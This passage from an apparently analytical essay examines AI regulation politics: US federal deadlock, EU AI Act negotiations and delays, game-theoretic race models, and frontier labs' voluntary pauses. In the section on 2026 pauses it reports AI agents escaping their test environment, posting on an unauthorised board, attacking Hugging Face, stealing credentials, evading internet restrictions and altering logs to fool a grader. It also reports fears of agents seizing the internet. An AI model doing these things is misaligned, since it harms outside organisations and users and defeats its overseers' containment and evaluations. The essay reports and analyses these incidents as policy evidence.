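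Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. To override a presidential veto, it would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. A veto is a real possibility, and Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that only a light-touch bill is likely to survive one. Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

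None of the three speakers at the December panel (Schruers, Fiefia and EPIC's director, Alan Butler) expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. A ceiling would have trouble getting through a Democratic House, and a floor might not get past the president.

Andreessen Horowitz and its allies can probably block a strict federal law, and the safety groups and their allies can probably block a weak one that overrides state laws. This kind of deadlock usually favours an industry that wants no regulation, but here it leaves the state laws in force. New York's and Illinois's laws are about to take effect, and more states may follow. If the states' requirements begin to differ, a strict national standard will look better to companies that now prefer the patchwork of state laws, even if their views on safety stay the same.

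## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, combines rules for a few frontier developers, like California's, with rules for many ordinary businesses, like Colorado's. In the summer of 2026, the EU postponed the rules for ordinary businesses and began enforcing those for frontier developers. The same institutions made both choices within weeks of each other, so the Act offers a better comparison than any two American states do.

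The rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that provide models able to do many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. A provider has more duties if its model carries "systemic risk", which the European Commission defines as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The high-risk rules apply to AI in sensitive uses. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, lending, insurance pricing, education and border control among them, along with products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

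| | General-purpose models | Models with systemic risk | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Every provider of such a model | A few developers, mostly American | Companies that make or use AI for hiring, lending, insurance, medical devices and much else |
| Main duties | Documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of the training data | The same, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Risk management, documentation, human oversight |
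| Duties begin | August 2025 | August 2025 | Originally August 2026 or August 2027; now December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the threshold

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. In June 2023, after ChatGPT had made such models famous, the European Parliament proposed duties for providers of all "foundation models", the name most people then used. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) reports that by 24 October, negotiators for Parliament, the Commission and the member governments were close to agreeing on tiered rules, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. Most of the companies in the top tier would have been American.

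On 9 November, France, Germany and Italy came out against any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser in Parliament, later said he would have put the chance of a deal that day at 10% at most, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Companies would publish data sheets about their models under a code of conduct, and the law would regulate only the uses of AI. The governments also wanted to give companies leeway over sanctions, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*.

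Mistral, a start-up in Paris, and Aleph Alpha, its German counterpart, argued mainly that strict rules would hold them back while American and Chinese rivals pulled further ahead. But the proposal they were fighting would have applied to anyone selling in Europe and put its strictest duties on their American rivals. They would not have carried the burden alone, so a company that only wanted to free ride should have supported the proposal.

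According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, the three governments feared that smaller European providers would lose trust and customers if a code bound only the large ones. That is a fair reason to want the same rules for everyone but a poor reason to want rules without sanctions, because customers who care about trust would presumably trust an enforceable rule more. A simpler explanation is that the two start-ups expected to grow into the top tier. Aleph Alpha had just announced $500 million in funding.

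The timing also counts against conditional cooperation. France and Germany hardened their position ten days after the United States acted through President Biden's executive order of 30 October. A defender of the collective action explanation could reply that an executive order is much weaker than a statute.

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, documents the access that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had to officials. Mistral had 22 employees, yet it met the head of the Commission's digital department about two months after its founding. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had said "we need more regulation" in 2022, while he was France's minister for digital affairs. A year later he held shares in Mistral and helped organise a letter from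 150 companies against the Act. His interests had changed, but so had the technology. A French government might also have protected a national champion without his help.

The final bargain came in December 2023, after 36 hours of talks.

| Proposal | Who would have had binding duties | Role of codes |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | Providers of all foundation models | Secondary |
| Council draft, 5 November | All providers, with more for the most powerful models | Secondary |
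| France, Germany and Italy, November | Nobody, unless they signed a code | Replace the law |
| Final deal, December | All providers, with more above 10^25 training operations | Help companies follow the law |

The three governments failed to keep the rules voluntary, since the duties were binding and the codes only supplemented them, but they did influence which companies would bear the cost. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker thought the threshold too high, because only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it (Hacker (2023)). Mistral's and Aleph Alpha's models were below it. Mistral's chief executive then called the Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder was content too. Although nothing had changed in Washington or Beijing in those weeks, the start-ups' objection faded once the expensive duties fell on other companies, as distributional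 conflict predicts.

Corporate Europe Observatory sees the deal as a victory for the American giants too. It repeats a journalist's report that their lobbying had waned by the end because Mistral was doing their "dirty work", and notes that Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral in February 2024. If Microsoft was using Mistral as a front, it got a poor result, because the one model that everyone agreed was over the threshold belonged to OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested billions.

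The threshold exempted European companies only temporarily. Reaching it takes a tenth of the computation that California's threshold requires. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Several flagship models had crossed the threshold by February 2025, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025). The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Mistral's Large 2, released in July 2024, was one of them. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can raise or lower the threshold without a new law, so companies near it still have a reason to lobby.

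### The Code of Practice

The Act describes model providers' duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice explains how to meet them. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and about 1,000 companies, researchers and campaign groups took part. The first draft appeared in November 2024 and the final version on 10 July 2025.

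Model providers had separate workshops with the drafters. According to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*, two campaign groups concluded that these workshops and other arrangements gave big technology companies "structural advantages". Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The American government also pushed back against the Code in a letter from its mission in Brussels (Kroet 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*).

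The list of systemic risks got shorter between drafts. The second draft required providers to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third, in March 2025, made that optional, a clear loss for civil rights groups. Under the final Code, every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A shorter list costs developers less, but it also suits safety researchers who want regulators to concentrate on catastrophes.

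Meta refused to sign the Code. On 18 July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta had a particular reason to worry because it gave away its most capable models and could do little to monitor or correct them afterwards. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that the copyright chapter went too far. This suggests that safety duties were not its main concern, perhaps because a safety framework can be a short document, while copyright rules affect the data on which the whole model depends. Both companies' choices are at least consistent with the burden that each part of the Code would have placed on them.

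The other signatories showed little sign of waiting for one another. Within about a day of publication, Mistral and OpenAI announced that they would sign. Anthropic followed on 21 July, three days after Meta had refused, and Google on 30 July. A company willing to cooperate only if every other company did would have held back after Meta refused. But Google mentioned in its announcement that other American developers were signing, so it may have cared what some of its rivals did.

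This is a weaker test than it seems, because signing the Code was hardly a sacrifice. The Act binds Meta whether it signs or not, and a company outside the Code has to prove its compliance another way. The Commission has also promised signatories "increased trust" and said it will focus on checking whether they follow the Code, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. If, for example, following the Code costs a developer €3 million and proving compliance another way costs €4 million, the developer saves money by signing, regardless of what its rivals do. The law had already removed most of the prisoner's dilemma. Testing whether any remains would require comparing how carefully signatories test their models when a rival does the minimum and when it does more.

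### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

The high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment and lending were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. It gave companies 16 more months for uses such as recruitment and 12 more for AI in products such as lifts.

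The Omnibus also added a ban on "nudification" apps and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban began on 2 December 2026. Legislators were therefore still willing to add AI rules when the costs fell on a few businesses that hardly anyone would defend.

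Technical standards are the official reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard, a detailed specification from a European standards body, can presume that it meets the legal requirement. Without one, a bank has to guess how accurate or well documented its credit-scoring system must be. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that the standards were late, that member states had been slow to set up national authorities, and that both problems would have raised companies' costs. This also explains why the rules for general-purpose models went ahead on time: the Code of Practice was ready. (Governments that had not set up their authorities were, of course, citing their own lateness.)

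The Commission's proposal fitted this reason well because it tied the delay to the missing standards. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the rules would have started 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the member governments dropped the earlier trigger and fixed the start at those final dates. If the Commission had confirmed in January 2027 that everything was ready, its proposal would have required recruitment software to comply by July 2027. Under the final law, the software's makers have until December 2027. The change could only postpone the rules. Parliament defended it as more predictable, which does help companies plan their budgets, but missing standards cannot justify a delay that continues after the standards arrive.

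Other parts of the Omnibus have even less to do with standards. It softened companies' duty to train their staff in AI and extended some of the relief for small businesses to medium-sized ones. It also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and into separate legislation, for which the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements by August 2028. Germany has a very large machinery industry, and its chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had pushed for cuts to the rules on industrial AI. His allies in Parliament called those rules a "corset". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that negotiations broke down over these cuts, and that Merz's own coalition partners, the Social Democrats, had urged their colleagues in Brussels to oppose them. This looks like an ordinary distributional conflict, with parties from the same national government on opposite sides.

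Pressure from the many companies that would pay to comply can therefore explain what the standards do not. In July 2025, more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. They got a delay only for the high-risk rules, whose costs fell on a large number of mostly European businesses, much as Colorado's employers did. However, there is little evidence about who lobbied on the Omnibus itself, and the 569 votes for it suggest that many members who had supported strict rules also thought a delay reasonable.

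The third explanation is fear of falling behind the United States and China. Chatham House, a British think tank, attributes the EU's shift towards "competitiveness" to industry pressure, worries about growth and fear of an American backlash. But the EU kept the rules for general-purpose models on schedule. If the race to build the best models had driven the Omnibus, the EU would probably have delayed those rules first, because they directly affect Mistral's attempt to catch up and the American government had complained about the Code.

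The fear could instead be about using AI, since a German factory that adopts it slowly may lose orders to a Chinese one. That is plausible for machinery, although a Chinese manufacturer that sells in Europe must also meet European rules. It is much less plausible for a French school or a Spanish employer screening job applicants, neither of which competes with China. Late standards probably best explain why there was a delay, while domestic pressure better explains its length and the special treatment of machinery.

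### Enforcement against model providers

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum fine for a violation.

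Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. On 24 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then, and that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. His firm represents such providers in the EU. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

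OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face had just tested the Act's duty to report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving death, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular use and did not adapt it when they added general-purpose models. A hack that steals data but breaks nothing physical may fall outside the definition. The Commission's guidelines and the Code extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is legally binding.

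OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office but did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded a software package registry and some tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. The Institute for Law & AI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain the difference. The Hugging Face hack was also already famous, so OpenAI gave up little secrecy by reporting it. Monitoring that depends on what companies choose to report is a weak remedy for free riding, because careless developers have the most reason to interpret their duties narrowly.

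By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which safety groups, researchers and two members of Parliament asked for full enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market. They complained that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results. They had reason to worry, since the Commission was still asking questions and the companies knew far more than it did. But the rules had remained in place until their enforcement date, unlike those for high-risk uses.

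### Why Europe did not wait

The EU passed the Act without a treaty and without waiting for the United States. The strong version of the collective action theory cannot explain this, but the weak version can, because it allows that a free rider may still take some precautions alone. On that version, the EU's later retreat on high-risk uses might show how far it was willing to go by itself.

Distributional conflict more easily explains the rules for general-purpose models. Most of the developers that would pay to meet the strictest duties were American, while Europeans would share the safety benefits. Illinois was in the same position when it required audits of companies in San Francisco. The two European developers that might have had to pay had enough influence to almost stop the deal, and negotiators set the threshold above their models. The high-risk rules are harder to explain this way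 because they bind so many European companies. Perhaps those companies weren't following the talks closely in 2023, when negotiators were bargaining over foundation models and the companies' own duties were almost three years away.

Missing standards can explain why some of the Act's dates proved unrealistic, but not why the Act passed, because legislators set the dates before the standards existed.

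Another argument is that the EU sacrificed little by acting first. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argued that the size of the EU's market allows it to set rules for the world. Companies want to sell to about 450 million Europeans, who cannot easily move elsewhere. If making one product is cheaper than making two, companies apply the European rule everywhere, and may ask their own governments to adopt it so that local competitors face it too. This also requires regulators willing to set strict rules and able to enforce them.

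The argument works better for some AI duties than for others. Suppose a developer has decided to stay in Europe and faces these invented costs.

| European duty | Extra cost of doing it worldwide | Extra cost of treating Europe differently | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model for help with biological weapons | €0, since it is the same model everywhere | €5 million for a separate model | Everyone gets the tested model |
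| Wait six weeks before release | €30 million in lost profit elsewhere | €2 million to run a later European launch | Only Europeans wait |

A duty spreads beyond the EU when its value in the second column is smaller than its value in the third. Tests and safety frameworks should therefore spread by themselves, but delays should not. Rules for high-risk uses should spread less than tests of models, because a company can often change the settings of its recruitment software for European customers at little cost.

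Few governments have copied the Act. Chatham House concludes that the Brussels Effect "has yet to materialize" in AI, and that many countries that might have followed the EU have turned away from strict regulation or towards agreements with the United States or China. South Korea is a partial exception, with a broad AI law in force since January 2026. But EU rules have had some success spreading through companies, since the Code of Practice made California's SB 53 easier for developers to accept.

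If rules spread, a government that faces a collective action problem has more reason to act alone. In the earlier model, a party acting alone chose an effort of b/c, or 2 with b = 10 and c = 5. Suppose that each unit of Europe's effort leads others to add half a unit of their own. Europe's best choice is then

a = b(1 + 0.5)/c = 3

If the others turn out not to follow, it falls back to 2. A retreat after American deregulation would fit this, and it should be largest for the high-risk rules, which spread least. But pressure from European businesses would produce the same pattern, so the Omnibus does not favor either explanation.

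European officials seem to think the Act has not solved the problem. Uuk reports that they renewed their push for a global pact on AI after the American midterms. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, warned that incidents like the Hugging Face hack are often international and likely to recur. The EU can fine a California developer that sells in Europe, but the Act's authority is much less certain over a model that its developer never puts on the European market, such as the unreleased one that did most of the damage in July.

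## Companies' own safety commitments and the 2026 proposals to slow down

Frontier developers wrote safety rules for themselves before any American legislature wrote rules for them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their work and asked the rest of the industry to slow down. The collective action explanation is strongest here because developers openly say they would do more if their rivals did.

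### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

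A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. (Enmity need not involve dislike. A developer that would go bankrupt if it came second also has a high e.)

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All choose the same s, and each wins one time in n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than watching a rival win, so the team gains εse/µ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain equals the cost at

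s = µ/(en)

and teams choose total safety if the formula gives 1 or more. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each chooses 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster.

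| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. A higher µ makes it safer, because capability then decides the winner and teams gain little by skimping on safety. Surprisingly, knowledge adds to the danger. A team that knows it is weak takes large risks to have any chance, and a leader that knows its rival is close takes risks to stay ahead. Once teams know their own capabilities, sharing that information can lower the risk, as in the third row, or raise it, as in the fourth.

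In the first row, each team's expected payoff is 0.25 without a rule and 0.5 under a rule that requires total safety, so both should want the rule. But when all capabilities are known, the most capable team always wins, and its safety equals its lead divided by e. With a lead of 0.1 and e = 0.5, the rule raises the leader's payoff from 0.2 to 1 and the runner-up's from 0.1 to 0.5. If e is 1, the runner-up gets nothing with or without the rule. So even in a pure race model, a leader has more reason than its rivals to ask for regulation.

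### Racing for customers

According to an essay on AI governance from the Future of Humanity Institute, developers will want to "cut corners" if they believe they are in a winner-take-all race. But several AI companies have sold competing models for years, so competition for customers may be a better description.

The earlier two-party example needs only one more term for this. Suppose that company i loses r to its rival for each unit by which it is more careful, and gains r for each unit by which it is less careful:

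U_i = b(a_i + a_j) − (c/2)a_i² − r(a_i − a_j)

Each company's effort is again a, the value of a unit of effort to each company is b, and c determines how fast costs rise. Each company now chooses a = (b − r)/c. With b = 10, c = 5 and r = 8, effort is 0.4, compared with 2 without the race. If a rule binds both companies to the same effort, neither loses customers to the other, so r no longer matters and the best common effort is still 4. The table gives company i's payoffs.

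| | j chooses 4 | j chooses 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| i chooses 4 | 40 | −24.8 |
| i chooses 0.4 | 72.4 | 7.6 |

A binding rule raises each company's payoff from 30 to 40 without the race, and from 7.6 to 40 with it. Companies in a fierce race should therefore be among the strongest supporters of a law that covers them all.

A promise to match the other company changes nothing by itself, because company i does better choosing 0.4 whatever company j does. Repeated dealings can help, as they did without a race. A company will still keep a promise to choose 4 if it values each year's payoff at least half as much as the previous year's. If the other company needs two years to notice a breach, that minimum rises from 50% to about 71%. Outside evaluators help by shortening the delay. But none of this works if a company expects the next model to settle the race, because it then has no later years of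 cooperation to lose.

Promises matter more if a company can't win customers by being less careful than its rival. Suppose a company loses r when it is more careful than its rival but gains nothing when it is less careful. Each company then does best by matching the other's level of care, if that level is between 0.4 and 2. An announcement could be enough to move both companies from 0.4 to 2, but not to 4.

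In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which caution attracts business and staff, which would make r negative. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. If r were −5, each company would choose an effort of 3 without any law. A negative r is plausible for visible practices that take little time, but less plausible for a long delay, since customers can buy another company's model the same day.

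### Escape clauses

The companies had already planned for less careful rivals in their safety policies. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic had a similar clause in its 2024 policy, and Google DeepMind said in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on what other developers did.

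A company might include such a clause because it fears losing customers, or because a rival's carelessness can make its own safeguards less useful. If anyone can get instructions for a biological weapon from one model, a second model's refusal to provide them protects fewer people. In the race example, a fall in b from 10 to 9 would halve each company's effort, from 0.4 to 0.2. OpenAI's condition about overall risk fits the second reason, although the clause would also be convenient for a company that was losing customers.

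Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, but Anthropic did not wait for any particular rival to release one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays complaints from Nathan Calvin of the safety group Encode, including the dropped promise, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and a separate, weaker framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with the law. Amodei replied with a list of Anthropic's costly choices, such as delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Both lists can be accurate, since a company in a race may take some costly precautions and refuse others.

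Company policies also include little about what developers would do together if their precautions failed. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies invest too little in joint responses because each would bear the cost of its investment while the benefits would be spread widely. It suggests that companies tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular warning signs, which could have been useful in July 2026.

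### Pauses that no law required

That month, OpenAI tested how well about 1,200 AI agents could exploit software flaws. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. The agents escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that they expected to find the test answers on Hugging Face, and later altered their activity records to trick the automated grader.

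Anthropic had similar, less severe incidents. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Both companies then stopped some of their work.

| Announced | Company | What it stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training by trial and reward, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
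| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests; riskier training environments, for several weeks | Its models' break-ins |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent that got around internet restrictions during training |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next generation of models, until January or later | No incident, according to Amodei |

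OpenAI gave the dates of its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its August pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work.

OpenAI later said its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. A company that cooperates only when its rivals do would have waited to find out. These pauses therefore count against the strong version of the collective action theory, in which nobody acts first.

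They are compatible with the weak version, because an incident gives a company new reasons to be careful. If the attack raised the value OpenAI places on a unit of safety from 10 to 20, OpenAI's best choice in the race example would rise from 0.4 to 2.4, even if no rival changed anything.

Liability is one such reason. After July, OpenAI could hardly claim in court that it had not foreseen its agents breaking into other companies' systems, so a lawyer might reasonably have recommended a pause regardless of what Anthropic or Google did.

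Reputation, especially among staff, was another factor. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links OpenAI's caution to employee resignations, warnings from former researchers and disclosures about agents escaping their test environments. OpenAI was also short of computing power at the time and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. Pausing training can free chips to serve paying customers, so the pause may have cost less than it seemed, but there is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason.

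The agents also directly threatened OpenAI's own work. They tried to corrupt the system that graded them, and a company needs reliable test results to know whether its product works. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to fix the problem even if no outsider would ever be harmed.

Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain this way. Amodei said no safety incident had caused it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. The company also said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

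But the delay covers only part of Anthropic's work. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues. The company also released two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the same month, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Anthropic's shares, which were listed on 19 November, rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors do not seem to have thought the delay very costly, but a one-day rise after a volatile first week of trading is weak evidence.

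The delay also fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the winner's safety equals its lead divided by e when teams know each other's capabilities. A company that is well ahead can be careful and still win. If Anthropic was in the lead, it would have chosen to delay even in a race, so the delay does not show that the race had stopped mattering.

### From the employees' letter to the White House accord

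The public campaign for a slowdown began with staff. In late July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which said that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece 2026). The letter asked for the ability to slow down later, which commits a company to much less than slowing down now. Material interest is a poor explanation for the signatories' support, as it is for that of the employees who backed SB 1047.

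Mowshowitz wrote in August, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, that much of the disagreement about slowing down came from different expectations of how fast AI would otherwise advance. Two people with the same interests and the same fear of free riding could therefore disagree about whether to slow down.

By early September OpenAI's leaders were asking for a slowdown too. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) appeared on 9 September, and two days later Siddiqui reported that Altman had told staff he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals.

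In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, such a group could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argued that an extra year or two would now be valuable because researchers had something to study.

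His plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would try to extend the limits to authoritarian countries. Anthropic promised only the first step regardless of what others did. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators could publish their conclusions, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Infobae objected that this lets others watch Anthropic but does not slow it down. The objection was fair in September, and Anthropic's delay in November partly answered it.

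Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would admit evaluators with similar access. This is the clearest case of one developer matching another, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI had been waiting for Anthropic to go first. Going without outside evaluators would win OpenAI few customers, so this case is close to the version of the race in which an announcement is enough. It would have been more informative if OpenAI had matched a limit on progress.

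The other leaders' support was vaguer. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman endorsed the full plan. Musk says in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* that research itself is unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would let a company like his xAI keep trying to catch up.

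Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with the proposal. ETV Bharat reported in September that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned Meta's own decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns. In effect, he argued that companies' private reasons for caution are strong enough. Meta's delay gives this argument some support, but Meta was also trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, and a common limit on progress might have kept it behind.

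President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". But on 29 September he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and has no legal force. Meta saw no need for a common slowdown and Anthropic wanted one, but both could sign because the accord required little of them. The outside auditors might still make later promises easier to check.

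### Who would gain from a common slowdown?

Karpf noted that Anthropic was ahead in the race it proposed to slow, but whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on the form it takes. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability, the follower's scores 80, and each improves by 20 points a quarter.

| Slowdown | Follower's position afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 20 points, or one quarter, behind |
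| Both stop for a quarter | Still 20 points, or one quarter, behind |
| Neither may improve by more than 10 points a quarter | Still 20 points behind, but now needs two quarters to catch up |
| Neither may exceed 120 | Level with the leader after two quarters |

A limit on how fast AI may improve lengthens the time it takes followers to reach the leader's current level, while a ceiling on its abilities removes the leader's advantage. If companies choose proposals that suit them, a leader should prefer speed limits and a follower should prefer ceilings. In November, Amodei proposed speed limits. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. This matches the prediction if Anthropic was ahead. But the match may be a coincidence, because OpenAI had powerful unreleased models and its limits were meant to rise as safety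 measures and human abilities improved.

Companies could also gain from a slowdown for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose that two developers each earn $20 billion a year and can spend $8 billion on a new generation of models. If only one does, it takes $10 billion in sales from the other. If both do, their sales stay the same and each keeps $12 billion instead of $20 billion. Each does better by spending, whatever the other does, so this is also a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to slow down would solve it. The developers would save $16 billion between them, but their customers would have to wait longer for better models.

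A company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown, and would honour it if others did, may still be asking for something that harms the public. Even if the collective action explanation correctly describes the companies' behaviour, it doesn't show that the public also gains.

The American Conservative makes much the same charge as Sacks, and calls Amodei's plan a cartel. It also questions the evaluators' independence, reporting that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, roughly thirty times the cost of evaluating one model a year from each of 15 companies at The Future Society's highest price. Evaluators paid that much would defend such rules hard, but would also have a reason not to upset their client.

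A slowdown helps the public if companies use the extra time to make their models safer, but it also delays the models' benefits. Amodei takes this delay seriously, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Patients would be worse off if companies used the time only to protect their profits, which is one reason it matters whether evaluators can check what developers do with it.

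### What antitrust law allows

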